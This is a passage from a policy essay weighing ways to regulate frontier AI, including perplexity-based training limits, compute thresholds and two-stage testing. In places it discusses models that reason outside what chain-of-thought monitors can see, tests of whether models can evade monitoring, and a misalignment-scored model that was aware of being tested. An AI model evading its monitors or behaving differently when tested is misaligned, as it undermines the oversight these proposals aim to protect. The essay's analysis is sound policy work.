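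*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government learn to measure capabilities with an index such as Epoch AI's, and include some private tests to make cheating harder. Outside evaluators could also run these tests on internal models, which matters because a company may use its best model internally for months. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had a model in November that scored 6.9 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index than Fable 5.2, its best public model.

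But an index averages many abilities, and a model with a modest average may be excellent at the one that matters. Lifland and colleagues would eventually regulate risk itself rather than capabilities. In the system they prefer, independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company with a very capable model could then comply through better safeguards or a safer design.

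Two assessors would be unlikely to agree on whether a company's monthly risk is 0.5 or 2 percent. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments would be subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. They recommend starting with simpler rules and moving to risk limits after more preparation. That order seems right, because even an operation count that is off by half is easier to check than an estimate of a probability nobody can observe.

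### Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss

On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a different measure, how well a model predicts text. Pachocki argues that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text, so better prediction should indicate more intelligence to harness.

Perplexity is another way to express the pretraining loss:

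perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If those figures use natural logarithms, the perplexities are 2.14 and 2.08. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity close to 2, but does not know what they will be.

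Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This industry standard would restrict developers much more than the compute thresholds in the laws above, because a developer that reached a limit would have to stop until it met the milestone, while one that crosses 10^26 operations in California has to publish something.

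Loss can keep falling after models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests and those tests stop being useful. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. And a developer can measure it after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that may make a model more dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called it a much better direction than compute alone because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Those gains show up in the loss, at least when they occur in pretraining, but not in a compute count.

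Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a 1,000-word passage, so that the total loss is 1,200 for both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the passage | 1,200 | 1,200 |
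| Tokens in the passage | 1,300 | 1,750 |
| Loss per token | 0.92 | 0.69 |

They predict the text equally well, yet B appears to have reached the range that worries Pachocki, while A appears far from it. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Both companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could do this fairly easily.

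Pachocki acknowledges the problem of comparison and three others: the loss isn't connected to tests that tell a developer what to fix, it omits progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that improvements in methods would accumulate unused under a cap. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, methods would be about 2.4 times as efficient after six months under the cap. Capabilities could jump if the cap then ended or one company broke it. Somebody could also steal the unused methods.

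Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party decides whether companies have complied. They think the time gained would probably be worth a faster catch-up later. They would also like the limits to cover research into better training methods.

### Kaplan's answer

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. He would keep loss as an early warning but objects to using it as a limit. 机器之心 sets out his three reasons, using Anthropic's figures.

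A given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining strength also hardly differed between GPT-4 and the more capable GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected the comparison. Since early 2026 the mismatch has been reversed. METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores as large as the acceleration in its loss improvements.

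Kaplan also expects companies to distort the measure once it limits them, even without setting out to cheat. A developer could change how it reduces the size of parameter updates at the end of pretraining, or add other training goals, and get a worse loss but an equally good final product. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but would find it much harder to tell whether a company that switched to predicting several tokens at a time was gaming the rule or had found a better method.

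His third objection is about safety. If developers couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more reinforcement learning on smaller models, and Kaplan thinks this could make the models less safe. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in four models, with lower scores being better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
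| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan suggests that models with stronger pretraining generalise better from their alignment training. Heavy reinforcement learning, by contrast, can magnify any mistake in how a practice task gives rewards. He calls the evidence preliminary, and it is thin. It covers only four models, all from one company, and the model with the best score was also the most aware of being tested.

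OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, including at Anthropic, where Mythos 5.1 has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. He replies that better pretraining also improves the models used to monitor for bad behaviour. He may be right, but nothing guarantees that the monitors will improve as fast as the models they monitor.

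On the whole, Kaplan's argument against a limit based on loss alone is stronger. But Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", so their positions are closer than the debate suggests. Kaplan would combine loss with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, and both companies have promised to admit them. Anthropic also favours a waiting period, much like the one in SB 27, before a company uses a new model for research on AI capabilities.

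### Judging the measures by the same criteria

A measure used to decide which models a law covers should ideally be known before training, cheap to obtain, hard to game and closely related to the actual risk, and it should place little burden on small developers.

| | Training compute | Developer's revenue or research spending | Tests of dangerous abilities | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
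| Known before training? | Yes, apart from late changes of plan | Yes | No, only as a forecast | No, but known before reinforcement learning |
| Cheap to measure? | Yes, from training logs | Yes for revenue; harder for research spending | No | Yes, once developers share a test text |
| Hard to game? | Mostly, except through distillation | Mostly, though a company could move research to a partner | Only for abilities that customers want | No |
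| Close to actual risk? | Loosely | Very loosely | Yes, if testers work hard enough | Loosely |
| Light on small developers? | Yes, but less so as training gets cheaper | Yes | No, unless another rule exempts them | Yes, while low losses remain expensive |

A lawyer can apply either compute or company size as a measure before training starts, and neither requires much from a small firm. Only tests of dangerous abilities come close to measuring what lawmakers care about, but they are the most expensive and come the latest. Loss is easy to compute, but it is the easiest measure to distort and misses much of what happens after pretraining. It seems most useful to a developer deciding when to test a model, or to an inspector who can see the training code.

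An order to stop training needs a better measure than a reporting requirement does, because a company facing such an order has a strong motive to game the measure and loses a lot if the measure is wrong.

### Achiam and Shavit: what a threshold protects

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, argued about compute thresholds in 2026. Achiam rejects them, while Shavit defends them as a protection for smaller models.

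R1 and the leading Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations are good evidence against compute thresholds as a measure of danger. But they don't refute Shavit's defence of thresholds, which requires only a clear line below which developers can carry on without asking a lawyer or a regulator, even if compute doesn't track danger closely.

A compute threshold makes it clear which developers a law covers. A student who trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens can multiply those two numbers by 6, get 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and know that every general threshold is at least a hundred times higher. The White House's framework of August 2026 has no such threshold. It is voluntary, but a binding law with the same vague wording would leave many more developers unsure whether it covered them, and an official who disliked open models could interpret it to include those models.

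A test based on the developer's revenue or spending would also protect the student. The difference appears when a rich company trains a small model, which Shavit's compute threshold would exempt. That is fair if the model is a spelling corrector, but it leaves a serious gap if the model was distilled from the company's best one. So his argument is a good reason to have some numerical floor, but a weaker reason to base it on compute alone.

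The protection also lets every developer below the line ignore the law, including one that has found a way to build something dangerous with little compute. That risk is remote for the student's model but not at 10^25 operations, as R1 showed.

### A cheap filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, in which a compute threshold only decides which models get tested, combines some strengths of both measures. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for little more than the tests, and a small developer doesn't have to pay for any tests. The exact threshold also matters less, because it no longer has to mark where danger begins.

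The design can't help with a model that the filter misses. Suppose developers release 20 dangerous models, of which 16 are above the threshold, and the tests detect three-quarters of the models they are meant to catch. The share found is

(16 ÷ 20) × 0.75 = 0.6

or 12 models. If the tests became perfect, regulators would find 16. The other four would still go untested, because their developers had no duty to test them. Better tests can't correct for a bad filter, and the filter gets worse each year as methods improve, unless someone lowers the number.

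Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would let fewer dangerous models escape testing for a while, but developers would have to test more harmless ones. Another option is to require tests when a model meets either of two criteria. Existing laws that combine a financial threshold with the compute threshold require both to be met, which exempts small companies but also leaves more models untested. A law could instead require tests if a model took more than 10^25 operations to train or if its developer spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A rich laboratory would then have to test its best small model too. To keep the burden reasonable, it could test only the most capable model in each family and those that differ from it in some important way.

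That would still miss a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations by a company with 30 employees. The government could look for such models by testing popular new releases, as AISI does with advanced ones, and then designate the dangerous ones under a power like the European Commission's. Officials would choose which models to test based on signs such as a surprising benchmark score. This could work reasonably well for a model that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer has published the weights, the test comes too late to prevent copying, but it can still give hospitals or software companies some time to prepare.
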